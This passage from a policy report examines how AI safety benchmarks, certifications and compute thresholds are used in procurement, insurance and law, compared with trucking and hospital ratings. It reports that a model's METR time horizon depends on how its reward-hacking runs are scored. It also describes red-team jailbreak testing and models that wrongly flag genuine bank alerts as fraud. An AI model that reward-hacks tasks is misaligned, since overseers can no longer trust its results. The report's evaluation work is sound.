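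An earlier memo partly addresses the objection. In *Driving Efficient Acquisition of Artificial Intelligence in Government*, Vought (2025) told agencies in April to test proposed systems as far as practicable. An agency that runs an independent evaluation must use data it has defined itself, which should be inaccessible to the vendor and resemble what the system will meet in use. This makes it hard to train a model on the questions, and the result applies to the agency's own job. But scores from different agencies are hard to compare, since a model that gets 90% on one agency's test and 80% on another's may have done equally well on both. The memo also lets agencies leave the testing to the vendor, provided that they watch closely and get detailed results.

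### The Pentagon wants its own tests

Defence buyers have come closest to requiring a score. In a memo of 9 January 2026, the Department of War (2026), as the administration now calls the Department of Defense, ordered its chief AI office to establish benchmarks for "model objectivity" within 90 days and make them a primary purchasing criterion. A critic quoted in the R Street Institute's *Tech leader* called that timeline unrealistic for such a difficult problem. The department doesn't appear to have published the benchmarks since, which would leave the requirement without a public score.

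The same memo also made speed a primary criterion. Vendors should be able to deliver their latest models to the department's users within 30 days of public release, which leaves little time for testing. The department accepted this, writing that the risks of moving too slowly "outweigh the risks of imperfect alignment".

Section 1533 of the US defence act for fiscal year 2026 requires the Department of Defense to set up a team to oversee AI models and write a department-wide assessment framework with performance standards (Congressional Research Service, 2026). The Institute for Law & AI counts this among the act's most notable AI provisions. AI Law Wiki's *NDAA FY2026 AI Provisions* gives June 2026 as the deadline for the team and June 2027 for the framework. The framework could include a standard score, but the act doesn't name one.

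DefenseScoop's *Pentagon, IC want industry to provide an ‘evaluation harness’ to standardize testing* (2026) describes MYSTIC DEPOT, a March solicitation in which the Pentagon and the intelligence agencies sought benchmarks specific to government work and software to run them on any vendor's system. The software was also meant to compare people working alone, AI working alone and the two together. Bidders had to explain how they would validate the benchmarks and make them hard to game. ExecutiveGov adds that the benchmarks had to be reliable and distinguish levels of performance. The demand for validation is encouraging, though it doesn't show that any bidder could meet it.

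Outside specialists thought the Pentagon needed help with benchmarking. The Federation of American Scientists' *Moving Beyond Pilot Programs to Codify and Expand Continuous AI Benchmarking* says that the department lacks standardised, enforceable safety benchmarks and proposes safety thresholds at the point of purchase. It recommends HELM, the Stanford project that includes HELM Safety, as a guide for designing military tests. CSIS's *The Pentagon's AI Problem Isn't Algorithms, It's Evaluation* says there are too few proper benchmarking studies. Both papers argue for future use, so they are examples of citing benchmarks rather than relying on them.

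### Singapore's voluntary reports

Singapore has built public tools for testing AI but doesn't require anyone to pass the tests. Bird & Bird's *AI as a digital asset Singapore* explains that a company can run its model through the government-backed AI Verify toolkit, which produces a test report to share with customers. An accompanying draft catalogue recommended a minimum set of safety evaluations before a language model's release. The *Starter Kit for Testing LLM-Based Applications for Safety and Reliability* (2026), from IMDA, the government's media and technology agency, gives companies voluntary guidelines for testing their applications.

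IMDA drew on a pilot in which more than 30 companies took part in real-world testing. This is evidence that companies used the tests, though it comes from the programme's organiser. It doesn't show that any customer rejected a supplier because of a report.

In May 2026 the foundation behind AI Verify also announced a scheme to accredit testing firms. The scheme would start by the third quarter, according to Singapore EDB's *New Singapore scheme to certify firms that test and jailbreak AI systems* (2026). Accreditation could make results more reliable by keeping out incompetent testers. Buyers would still have to read the test report, because a competent tester may find that a product is bad.

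### What a general benchmark missed in Nigeria

A buyer who relies on a general safety benchmark could overlook the failures most likely to hurt local customers. *Context-Aware Pre-Deployment Evaluation of AI Systems* (Uduimoh, Yusuf and Osho, 2026) examines this problem in Nigerian financial technology, where 87.5% of companies already use AI to detect fraud. In March 2026 Nigeria's central bank ordered banks and payment firms to install automated anti-money-laundering systems. It required yearly audits after installation but didn't specify any test before purchase.

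The researchers wrote 150 messages in English: 66 modelled on genuine alerts from Nigerian banks and payment companies, 58 scams and 26 that were merely suspicious. They asked six commercial models to classify the messages, and also gave the models 160 prompts designed to extract fraud material, such as a script for taking over someone's phone number. The table shows how four of the models performed after receiving a general instruction to refuse harmful requests and classify messages responsibly.

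| Model | Fraud prompts that produced harmful content | Genuine messages flagged as suspicious or scam |
|---|---|---|
| Mistral Small | 3.1% | 45.5% |
| GPT-4o mini | 4.4% | 39.4% |
| DeepSeek Chat V3 | 4.4% | 13.6% |
| Qwen 2.5 7B | 86.3% | 4.5% |

A buyer who looked only at refusals would see no difference between GPT-4o mini and DeepSeek, although GPT-4o mini raised almost three times as many false alarms. Mistral Small was the best of the four at refusing but the worst at recognising a genuine bank alert. Qwen's few false alarms are not reassuring either, because it identified none of the 58 scams before it received any instructions.

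An instruction that named Nigerian banks and described local fraud helped some models. With it, Llama 3.3 70B flagged only 6.1% of the genuine messages, though it still missed about a quarter of the scams. Mistral Small and GPT-4o mini each flagged 48.5% of the genuine messages, slightly more than with the general instruction.

Uduimoh and colleagues conclude that general benchmarks would give a buyer "no signal" about these failures. They base this on what the benchmarks contain. ToxiGen, BBQ and TruthfulQA have nothing on financial fraud, and HarmBench includes requests for harmful text but none to judge whether a message is genuine. They didn't run those benchmarks on the six models, so benchmark scores might still correlate with local performance for some other reason. The difference between GPT-4o mini and DeepSeek makes such a correlation doubtful, at least for refusal tests.

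The evidence has other limits. The researchers invented the messages, one person judged all the fraud scripts, and several of the models were small or cheap. But the model fees for the whole study came to less than $2.50. Even with labour, which would cost far more, a bank could afford to test a system on its own alerts before buying it.

### From a test to an insurance policy

Insurers have a stronger reason than most buyers to want a measure of AI risk, because they must price it. The Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company, which arranges insurance, also produces AIUC-1, a standard for AI agents (systems that take actions as well as answer questions). Walsh (2026) gives an outsider's account in *We now have the AI benchmarking tools, but are they enough?*, written for the Institute of Analytics, a professional body.

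A developer seeking the certificate first submits to an audit covering data and privacy, security, safety, reliability, accountability and harm to society. Testers attack the agent with thousands of simulated misuses. If the agent meets the standard, the developer gets a certificate, which an insurer can use to decide whether to cover the agent and for how much. The standard requires new evaluations every quarter. For a buyer, the result is simply whether the agent has a certificate.

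This counts as use because the result can affect a contract. Its effect on premiums is less clear. Walsh says that insurers increasingly base premiums on full compliance but gives no figures, and the certificate's promoters have an interest in the same claim. Walsh advises buyers to prefer certified products but warns that certification doesn't guarantee safety. An update to the underlying model can change an agent's behaviour between quarterly tests, and the tests don't establish whether the agent does its job well.

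Walsh's main objection is that one company writes the standard, judges compliance and sells the insurance. She compares this with the credit rating agencies before 2008, whose customers were the issuers they rated. The outside auditors weaken the comparison a little. So does the insurance, because an insurer that certifies dangerous agents has to pay the claims, whereas a rating agency didn't have to repay investors when a bond defaulted. But this gives the company a reason to be strict only if it bears a good part of the losses. If it earns a commission and passes the risk to other insurers, it gains from certifying more agents, much as the rating agencies gained from rating more bonds.

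Insurers could eventually use claims records to determine whether the certificate predicts harm. Suppose 4% of uncertified agents and 2% of certified ones cause a claim each year. An insurer would need to follow about 1,140 agents in each group for a year to have an 80% chance of detecting the difference at the usual 5% significance level. It would also have to account for careful companies being more likely to seek a certificate. Few private buyers could collect such data, so insurers may become the first users with both the records and the motive to check an AI safety score.

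Walsh also describes the AI Vulnerability Scoring System, which is much more like CVSS. It comes from the software security group OWASP and rates the severity of an AI system's risks from 0 to 10. She suggests that a team might advise its executives against a system rated 8.0 or above. This threshold is only an illustration, with no evidence that systems at 8.0 cause more harm than systems at 7.5. But the card industry's cut-off of 4.0 shows how easily such a number can become part of a rule.

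### What the laws ask for

The main AI laws require developers to assess their own risks and report what they did. They don't include a safety score, although lawmakers could have written one in, as the payment card industry did with CVSS.

| Law | Who has the main duties | What they must do | Minimum safety score |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act | Developers of general-purpose models with "systemic risk" | Evaluate and attack-test models, reduce risks, report serious incidents | None |
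| California's SB 53 | Developers of very large models with over $500 million in yearly revenue | Publish a safety framework and a report on each model, report serious incidents | None |
| New York's RAISE Act, from January 2027 | Large developers of frontier models | Publish safety plans, report incidents within 72 hours | None |

The EU's voluntary Code of Practice, which developers can use to show that they comply with the Act, asks them to define tiers of risk, decide in advance which risks are acceptable and, in many cases, bring in outside evaluators. Companies can therefore comply while setting different limits on acceptable risk. SB 53 leaves even more to the company, because it neither requires an outside audit nor sets a particular standard for the published reports.

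CSIS's *Toward a Federal Framework* finds that many of these frameworks require incident reporting, though the deadlines differ. California and the EU code set theirs by the severity of the incident. Illinois's SB 315 is a similar framework. *Trust but Verify* (Ziosi et al., 2026), a Carnegie Endowment report, says that SB 53 inspired similar frameworks in Illinois and New York, which makes a compulsory score there unlikely.

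The EU Act mentions benchmarks mainly as one way to decide whether a model is capable enough to need the extra duties. These benchmarks test capability, and a high score brings more obligations. The Act has separate rules for high-risk uses such as credit scoring, which will require providers to show that their systems are accurate and robust. Those rules don't apply until December 2027, and Uduimoh and colleagues point out that the rules exclude systems for detecting financial fraud, a use in which models performed very badly in their tests.

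Ziosi gives the best reason for leaving a score out of the law: AI changes so quickly that governments may entrench a bad policy by acting early or leave people exposed by waiting. SB 53 tries to avoid both risks by making companies produce evidence and letting public bodies check it. This approach comes from *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (2025), which called it "trust but verify". If a legislature wrote a benchmark into law today, every model could pass it within two years.

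The drawback is that outsiders get disclosures they can't easily compare. One company may publish its refusal rates and another a description of its review committee, and both may satisfy the law. Verifying these disclosures is also harder than requiring them. Ziosi and the other writers say California still needs to strengthen its ability to evaluate models. Some people who worked on the report have since joined Anthropic or OpenAI, so they know the industry well but also have ties to companies the law regulates.

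### Computing power as a stand-in for risk

The EU and California AI laws use the amount of computation spent on training to decide which models to cover. The EU presumes that a model has systemic risk if its developer used more than 10^25 arithmetic operations to train it. California's threshold is 10^26. President Biden's 2023 executive order on AI used the same threshold as California for its reporting requirements until his successor revoked the order.

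A common approximation for the operations needed to train a language model is:

Operations = 6 × parameters × training tokens

Parameters are the adjustable numbers inside the model, and tokens are the fragments of words it learns from. Some models use only some of their parameters for each token, and for those models only the active parameters count. The first row of the table uses the figures DeepSeek published for its V3 model, and the figures in the other two rows are invented.

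| Active parameters | Training tokens | Operations | Over the EU threshold | Over California's |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 37 billion (DeepSeek V3) | 14.8 trillion | 3.3 × 10^24 | No | No |
| 400 billion | 15 trillion | 3.6 × 10^25 | Yes | No |
| 1 trillion | 20 trillion | 1.2 × 10^26 | Yes | Yes |

Lawmakers had practical reasons to choose compute. A developer can estimate it before training begins, when there is no model to benchmark. More compute has generally produced more capable models, which can do more damage. Training runs of this size are also so expensive that a threshold exempts universities and small firms without naming them. Finally, a cut-off of 10^26 is easy to copy into a new rule. However, a compute figure depends more on the supplier's cooperation than a public benchmark score does, because outsiders can often only estimate it.

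The most obvious objection is that a model can be risky without being large. According to the Carnegie Endowment (2025), DeepSeek's latest models at the time fell below California's compute threshold, although US government testers had found them far easier to hijack and jailbreak than similar models from OpenAI and Anthropic. Compute measures the number of operations used in training, so a developer that skips every safeguard may have a lower number than one that spends extra operations on safety training.

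The relationship between compute and capability also changes, as Sara Hooker argued in *On the Limits of Compute Thresholds as a Governance Strategy* (2024). If better methods cut the compute needed for a given ability by two-thirds each year, an ability that takes 10^26 operations today, which is California's threshold, would take about 1.1 × 10^25 in two years. Letting a finished model spend longer on each answer can also make it more capable without adding to its training compute.

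Defenders reply that a compute threshold only triggers scrutiny. Lennart Heim and Leonie Koessler made this case in *Training Compute Thresholds* (2024), recommending compute as a first filter and closer evaluation to decide what safeguards a model needs. This defense works for harmless models above the threshold, whose developers have to do some testing and paperwork, but not for dangerous models below it, because they never get the closer evaluation.

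A compute threshold's mistakes matter less if the law provides another way to classify a model. The European Commission can designate a model below 10^25 operations as a systemic risk, and a developer above that threshold can argue that its model isn't one. California must review its definitions through a yearly state report from 2027, which may correct the threshold but won't cover individual models missed in the meantime. Still, compute has a narrower role in these laws than CVSS had in the old federal directive, because it determines who must look for flaws but sets no deadline for fixing them.

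### A time horizon that depends on cheating

In debates about AI risk, people increasingly cite a different capability number. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, estimates a model's time horizon, which is the length of task it can complete half the time. METR measures length by how long the task takes a skilled person. It gives models tasks of many lengths, mostly in software, and fits the curve from item response theory, with the task's length as the difficulty:

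P(success) = 1 / (1 + e^(−β × (log₂ h − log₂ t)))

t is the task's length, h is the model's horizon and β is how sharply the success rate falls as tasks get longer. A model with an eight-hour horizon and a β of 0.6 completes about 86% of one-hour tasks, half of eight-hour tasks and 14% of 64-hour tasks.

The number is popular because people who have never heard of a benchmark understand hours of human work, and because the scale has no maximum, so it can't saturate as a percentage can. But a model with an eight-hour horizon fails half the tasks of that length, so the score doesn't mean it can work unsupervised for a working day. The score also doesn't measure whether the model would use its ability to do harm.

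In June 2026, METR's time-horizon estimate for OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol was 11.3 hours, 71 hours or more than 270 hours, depending on how METR scored cheating. The estimate is lowest if runs with reward hacking count as failures and highest if they count as successes. The highest figure is about 24 times the lowest, a difference equal to a year and a half of progress if horizons double every four months. The larger estimates are also less certain because METR has few tasks that long, so they depend heavily on extending the curve.

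Counting cheating as failure is reasonable for someone who wants to know how much honest work a model can do, but less suitable for judging danger. A model that cheats more gets a shorter horizon and looks less worrying, even though its tendency to cheat is itself a reason to worry.

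## Whether a score can be corrected without losing its users

If METR replaced its time horizon with three estimates and a note about cheating, most of the people who quote the number would probably stop. Reformers of safety scores also risk losing users. They agree with critics that many scores don't support the conclusions people draw from them, but they want to keep the scores and improve them until they do. American regulators have tried this with scores for trucking companies and hospitals. Both times, they preferred arithmetic that the rated organisations could follow to a more sophisticated statistical model.

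### A score for trucking companies

The Federal Motor Carrier Safety Administration (FMCSA) has a staff of about 1,000 and oversees more than 500,000 truck and bus companies, known as carriers. Since December 2010 it has used its Safety Measurement System to decide which carriers to investigate.

*Federal Motor Carrier Safety* (2014), a report by Congress's audit office, GAO, explains the calculation. FMCSA takes the violations inspectors recorded at the roadside over the past two years and weights them by severity, from 1 for unlawful parking to 10 for reckless driving, with recent violations counting more. It divides the total by the number of inspections, or by fleet size adjusted for mileage, and then ranks the carrier against others with a similar amount of data. This gives a percentile from 0 to 100, where 100 is worst. Each carrier can get seven percentiles, in areas such as unsafe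 driving and vehicle maintenance, but no overall score. Most carriers can expect a warning letter or an investigation if their percentile for unsafe driving is 65 or above.

FMCSA also published most of the percentiles, which gave them a commercial use. A trade representative in Colorado told GAO that carriers could feel pressure to improve their scores to get ahead of competitors. According to FreightWaves' *FMCSA balancing the scales for fleets challenging bad Safer data* (2026), shippers, freight brokers and insurers look up a carrier's federal safety data before hiring or insuring it.

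GAO recalculated the scores of about 315,000 carriers using data up to December 2009 and checked which carriers crashed in the following 18 months. It found too little data to support the rankings. For each of 593 of the roughly 750 regulations it examined, fewer than 1% of carriers had a violation, and only two kinds of violation had a substantial and reliable relationship with crashes in every test. Two-thirds of carriers had fewer than four vehicles, and inspectors rarely saw them. If inspectors find violations in 20% of inspections at a typical carrier, such a carrier with three inspections has a 10% chance of violations in at least two of them, which would make it look very unsafe. With 30 inspections, it would almost never have violations in 20. CCJ's *GAO report criticizes CSA scoring, calls for changes* highlighted GAO's finding that, among carriers with an unsafe-driving score, those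 with fewer than 20 vehicles were over three times as likely as larger ones to exceed the cut-off.

GAO tried scoring only carriers with at least 20 inspections or 20 vehicles. FleetOwner's *Lack of data undermines CSA program, GAO says* reports that 67.1% of the carriers identified as high risk under this rule went on to crash. That figure makes the stricter rule look better than it is, because big fleets have more chances to crash. If every truck has 0.05 expected crashes over the period, a carrier with two trucks has a 10% chance of at least one crash and a carrier with 50 has a 92% chance, though both are equally safe per truck. GAO was still right that more data makes a score more reliable, and it acknowledged that fewer carriers would get one. Even under the existing rules, only 10.4% of the carriers in its analysis had an unsafe-driving percentile.

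In 2015 Congress took freight carriers' percentiles off the public website, but FMCSA kept using them, and bus companies' percentiles stayed public. Every carrier's inspection and crash records also stayed public, and the arithmetic is simple, so an outside firm can approximate the hidden percentiles. This may be why FreightWaves still listed percentiles in 2026 among the things a carrier's customers see. A score can be good enough for deciding whom to inspect first but too unreliable for closing a business. FMCSA also dropped a plan to use the scores in deciding whether a carrier was fit to operate, as GAO confirmed in 2020.

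### Why the agency rejected item response theory

Congress had also asked for an outside review, and the National Academies' *New Report Finds FMCSA's Safety Measurement System to Be Conceptually Sound* (2017) recommended that FMCSA develop a replacement within two years using item response theory, which researchers later applied to AI safety benchmarks. FMCSA was to adopt the new model only if it proved good at identifying carriers.

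FMCSA built the model, tested it and turned it down. FMCSA's *Revised Carrier Safety Measurement System* (2023) gives five reasons.

| FMCSA's objection to the new model | Accuracy or ease of use | How convincing it is |
|---|---|---|
| It mostly flagged small carriers with few inspections | Accuracy | Partly, since FMCSA could fix this by requiring more data |
| It ignored fleet size and mileage when judging unsafe driving | Accuracy | Fairly, since the carriers it flagged had much lower crash rates |
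| Most carriers and the public couldn't understand it | Ease of use | Fairly, since carriers have to act on the result |
| A carrier couldn't calculate its own result | Ease of use | Strongly, since it couldn't tell which violations to work on |
| It took four weeks to run, against two days | Ease of use | Moderately, since FMCSA updates scores monthly but faster software might help |

The most telling result, reported with the first objection, is that the new model produced results similar to the old score's when FMCSA applied its existing minimum-data rules and peer groups. The extra complexity therefore improved the results little, because a better formula can't supply data from inspections that never took place. However, FMCSA was judging a rival to its own system, and GAO later wrote that the new methodology FMCSA had tested might have addressed the limitations GAO had found.

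The old score does contain information about crash risk. In FMCSA's own test, carriers the score had flagged had a crash rate 61% higher than other carriers, and the high-risk group's rate was 178% above the national average. Like the car crash results, these figures are averages over large groups. GAO noted that outside evaluations had found weaker relationships for individual carriers, and an insurer that uses a small carrier's percentile to set its premium is relying on that weaker evidence.

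The statistical work also led to a simpler score. In *Enhanced Carrier Safety Measurement System (SMS)* (2024), FMCSA approved a revision that merges 959 violations into 116 groups, replaces the 1-to-10 severity scale with weights of 1 or 2, and smooths out the jumps that occurred when a carrier moved to a new peer group. FMCSA found that whether a violation had occurred mattered much more than how finely it was weighted, much as Dawes would have predicted. The revised method selects 3% more carriers, with a crash rate 10% higher than that of the carriers selected now.

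At the suggestion of the American Trucking Associations, FMCSA also agreed to call the seven groupings "compliance categories" instead of "safety categories". The new name is more modest and has no drawbacks. Five of the seven commenters who discussed item response theory welcomed the decision to drop it, mostly because they wanted a score they could explain to drivers. The Truck Safety Coalition proposed running the complex model alongside the simple one, which would have let FMCSA look for carriers that only one method caught.

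Carriers are still waiting for the revision. *FMCSA changes from 2025 to 2026* (2026), by Simplex Group, which sells compliance services, found in October 2026 that the official preview site still said "Coming Soon" and the old method was in force. Carriers got a better appeals process in September, however, with three stages of review and a deadline for each. They had challenged more than 71,000 records in 2024, according to FreightWaves. Appeals can remove a violation recorded against the wrong company, but they can't help a carrier with too few inspections.

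### Hospital stars that moved on their own

When the National Academies recommended item response theory for trucks, they said in their announcement that it had worked for hospital rankings. The Centers for Medicare & Medicaid Services (CMS), which runs the federal health insurance programmes, was rating hospitals with a related model that would soon fail. CMS had begun giving hospitals one to five stars in July 2016, based on dozens of measures sorted into seven groups. Death rates, safety, readmissions and patient experience each made up 22% of the total, and the other three groups made up 4% each.

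A latent variable model set the weights within each group. In the model, one hidden quality, such as "safety", influenced all the measures in the group, and the measures that moved together across hospitals got most of the weight. This method can make the weights very unstable, although it sounds more objective than having a committee choose them.

Suppose a safety group has two measures of infections and two of surgical complications. The infection measures correlate with each other at 0.30, the complication measures at 0.31, and the two pairs are unrelated. A model that estimates a single hidden quality will put all its weight on the complication measures, because their correlation is slightly stronger. If the infection correlation rises to 0.32 the next year, all the weight switches to infections. A hospital with excellent infection results and poor complication results would go from near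 the bottom of the safety ranking to near the top, even if none of its own results had changed.

In 2018, Rush University Medical Center in Chicago saw from a preview that its rating was about to drop from five stars to three. Its staff found that the rating model had moved most of the weight for safety from a composite of several patient-safety events to complications after hip and knee replacements. CMS postponed the release of the ratings.

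In 2021 CMS replaced the model with simple averages, so every measure in a group has the same weight, regardless of other hospitals' data. It combined the three small groups into one worth 12% of the score and compared hospitals with others that reported the same number of groups. Equal weights within a group are hard to justify in theory, but a hospital can calculate its own group scores and see what would improve them. The boundaries between star levels still depend on how all the hospitals' scores cluster, so a hospital can gain or lose a star because other hospitals' scores changed.

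A simple average also lets good results elsewhere offset poor safety. A hospital that is one unit below average on safety and one above on the other four groups gets 0.78 − 0.22 = 0.56, comfortably above average. As a partial safeguard, CMS has since decided that a hospital in the lowest quarter for safety can't get more than four stars beginning in 2026, and that any hospital in that quarter loses a star from 2027. This gives safety more influence without complicating what patients see, but it brings back a sharp cutoff, so two nearly identical hospitals can end up a star apart. A quarter of hospitals will also always fall below that cutoff, even if they all improve.

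Patients who distrust the stars can consult other ratings, but that may leave them more confused. *National Hospital Ratings Systems Share Few Common Scores and May Generate Confusion Instead of Clarity* (J. Matthew Austin and colleagues, 2015) compared ratings from *U.S. News*, Healthgrades, Consumer Reports and the Leapfrog Group. No hospital was a high performer in all four. Of the 844 that were high performers in at least one, only 10% were high performers in any other. The four systems measure different things, so the disagreement doesn't prove that any of them is wrong. But readers learn little from the label "top-rated hospital" unless they know who did the rating and what they measured. Several of the researchers had helped design Leapfrog's score, so the criticism comes partly from insiders.

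Buyers also adopt scores because they can cover suppliers that don't cooperate, but this has caused trouble for Leapfrog, a nonprofit founded by large employers. Leapfrog bases its A-to-F hospital safety grades partly on a voluntary survey. In 2025 five Florida hospitals that had declined to take part sued, complaining that Leapfrog gave them poor marks for the missing answers and presented the resulting grades as measures of safety. A federal judge ruled for the hospitals in 2026 under Florida's law against unfair and deceptive practices.

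Every way of treating missing answers has a drawback. Giving poor marks penalizes hospitals as if not answering meant they were unsafe, giving average marks benefits hospitals with something to hide, and leaving non-participants ungraded lets the worst ones opt out. An honest alternative would be to base the grade only on public data and label it accordingly, but hospitals would then have to be compared on that narrower basis. The AI Safety Index has the same difficulty with the four companies that didn't return its survey.

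### Four results instead of one

Reformers of AI scores have mostly proposed showing buyers more than one number. The most practical example is a Norwegian study, *When No Benchmark Exists* (Gautam, Schwall and colleagues, May 2026), which considers a public agency choosing a language model that can't find a safety benchmark in Norwegian for its intended work. One of the researchers works at the Norwegian Directorate of Health.

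The method uses two other AI models. An "auditor" plays the user and tries to provoke unsafe answers over five turns, and a "judge" rates each conversation from 0 (a critical failure) to 4. The score is the average rating rescaled to 0–100, and the critical-failure rate is the share of conversations rated 0. Models with the same score can have different critical-failure rates. For example, a model rated 2 in every conversation scores 50 with no critical failures, while one rated 0 in half its conversations and 4 in the rest also scores 50 but has a critical-failure rate of 50%.

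Before comparing products, the researchers checked that the method could detect a known difference by testing ordinary models against versions of the same models with their refusals disabled. With reasonably capable auditors and judges, a randomly chosen run of the ordinary model outscored a run of the version without refusals between 89% and 100% of the time. Among the ordinary models, a single run's score typically differed from the ten-run average by 8.3 points, while the average of nine runs differed from it by 0.9 points.

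They then compared two model families, Borealis and Google's Gemma 3, on 36 Norwegian scenarios. The differences in the table are in percentage points, and a negative difference in critical failures means Borealis had a lower rate of them.

| Size in billions of parameters | Borealis's lead in overall score | Difference in critical failures | Difference in critical failures, language scenarios |
|---|---|---|---|
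| 1 | 0.8 | −2.5 | +3.8 |
| 4 | 14.2 | −23.9 | Not higher |
| 12 | 7.0 | −4.7 | +2.5 |
| 27 | 6.0 | −7.5 | +3.8 |

A buyer could mostly rely on the overall score here, since Borealis also has fewer critical failures at every size. The repeated runs would keep the buyer from treating Borealis's lead at the smallest size as meaningful, because it is within the margin of error. An agency worried mainly about failures in the language scenarios would need the category results, because Gemma usually has fewer critical failures there. A ranking alone would put the highest-scoring model first without showing that it scored only 43.7, passed 21.7% of the scenarios and failed critically in 15.3%.

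Gautam and colleagues don't claim that the score measures safety in real public services. They ran their checks on eight scenarios, not the 36 used for the comparison. The result also depends heavily on the auditor. A very strong auditor pushes every model towards failure and removes the differences between them, so a supplier could argue for whichever auditor suits its product. Publishing the auditor's name lets a rival repeat the test with a different one, but this is a safeguard only if someone does it.

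Evaluation Cards, a website that collects results for thousands of AI models, grades the evidence instead of the model. A page shows who ran each test, whether outsiders could repeat it, which risks nobody tested and whether two results are comparable. Only about 3% of the scores have complete documentation of the test setup. For one leading model, the developer produced 31% of the results.

This would have helped the federal buyers who receive model cards full of the vendor's own tests. The site deliberately offers no ranking or seal of approval, but it does display a badge showing the percentage of a model's results that are fully documented (36% in one example). A hurried buyer could easily mistake that percentage for a safety score, even though a developer could document every test in full and still sell a dangerous model.

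Minimum requirements are one way to keep a single grade. *AgentStripes* (Naik, Poudel and colleagues, 2026) rates AI agents from 0 to 7 stripes on 40 capabilities, such as whether an agent needs approval for consequential actions. An agent must meet a level's minimum standards to reach it, and can't get more than two stripes without evidence from actual runs. In a trial on 30 public agents, the thresholds determined the levels and the weights made no difference, which removes a long-standing objection to combined scores.

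Twelve of the 30 agents got no level because the AI judges hadn't seen the necessary files. When the judges rated the same evidence twice, 27 of 30 levels stayed the same, but only 11 of 22 did when they saw different evidence. The researchers, most of whom work for the company that developed the scheme, say they haven't yet validated the levels.

### Shorter tests

Long tests are expensive to repeat and replace. *Efficient Safety Benchmarking via Item Response Theory* (Spagliardi, Silva and colleagues, 2026) showed how to shorten them. After each answer, a program updates its estimate of the model's safety and picks the question that would add the most information. On benchmarks where the short test could reach a rank correlation of 0.90 with the full one, it needed at least 80% fewer questions. On AIR-Bench 2024, it cut the number of questions by up to 99.9%, from 5,694 to about six.

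A correlation of 0.90 is less reassuring than it sounds for a buyer choosing between the top models. The researchers compared ten models at a time. If the first and second swapped places, and the third and fourth, and so on down the list, the correlation would still be 0.94. The short test also inherits any faults of the long one, because it is judged by how well it reproduces the long test's ranking.

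Adaptive tests also give different models different questions, so a supplier that loses may ask why its rival got different ones. FMCSA had a similar worry about carriers that couldn't calculate their own results. Spagliardi and colleagues also produced fixed short versions, with savings of 80% to 99.8%. These give every model the same questions but are easier to train on once the questions leak. Both kinds of test may be most useful for making frequent replacement affordable, with the tester drawing a new set each time from a large pool of secret questions.

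### What each remedy costs

| Remedy | What it fixes | What it leaves unsolved | Adoption feature it costs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Intervals | People treating chance differences as real | A test of the wrong thing | A clean cut-off |
| Profiles | Good results hiding bad ones | Buyers must choose their own weights | One ordered scale |
| Minimum standards per component | Good results hiding bad ones | Where to set the minimum | The ability to grade suppliers that withhold evidence |
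| Outcome checks | Scores that don't predict harm | Harms too rare or too recent to count | Low cost, and independence if only suppliers hold the records |
| Rotating tests | Memorised answers and training to the test | Risks missing from the whole pool | Comparison with earlier results |

A rule can avoid some of these drawbacks by using one end of an interval as its cut-off. If a buyer requires the lower end of the 95% interval to be above a 90% refusal rate, a model tested on 100 requests must refuse 96% of them, and one tested on 1,000 must refuse about 92%. The rule can still be stated in one line, and it gives suppliers a reason to pay for longer tests. But someone has to decide whether uncertainty should count against the party being scored. It is reasonable to make an AI supplier prove that its product is safe before a hospital buys it, but the same rule applied to trucks would fail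 most small carriers because they have too few inspections.

Profiles are the most informative remedy and the most likely to lose readers, as the headlines about Gray Swan's tracker suggest. They suit a purchasing team that will spend a week on the decision. For everyone else, minimum standards like those Euro NCAP and CMS now use put some of the same information into the grade itself. That makes them the best compromise for most public scores, if the issuer has evidence on every component. If it doesn't, reporting "not enough evidence" is more honest than guessing, although a supplier might prefer that result to a bad grade.

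Rotating a test's questions disrupts users least when some questions stay the same from one edition to the next, because the tester can use those to put old and new results on a common scale. But the shared questions have to stay secret for longer, so people have more to gain from stealing them than from stealing the others.

The truck and hospital scores kept their users. CMS replaced its formula but kept the five stars, so nobody had to learn a new scale. A private issuer may find this harder because, unlike a government agency, it has to compete for customers. The greater danger seems to be that people keep using the old version, as many have with CVSS. FMCSA's revision was still not in use almost two years after the agency approved it.

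Outcome checks are the only remedy that shows whether a corrected score is better than the one it replaces, and they require no extra effort from the score's readers. FMCSA could compare its methods because it has records of truck crashes, regardless of carrier. To do the same for AI, someone would first have to require companies to report their incidents and how much their systems are used.
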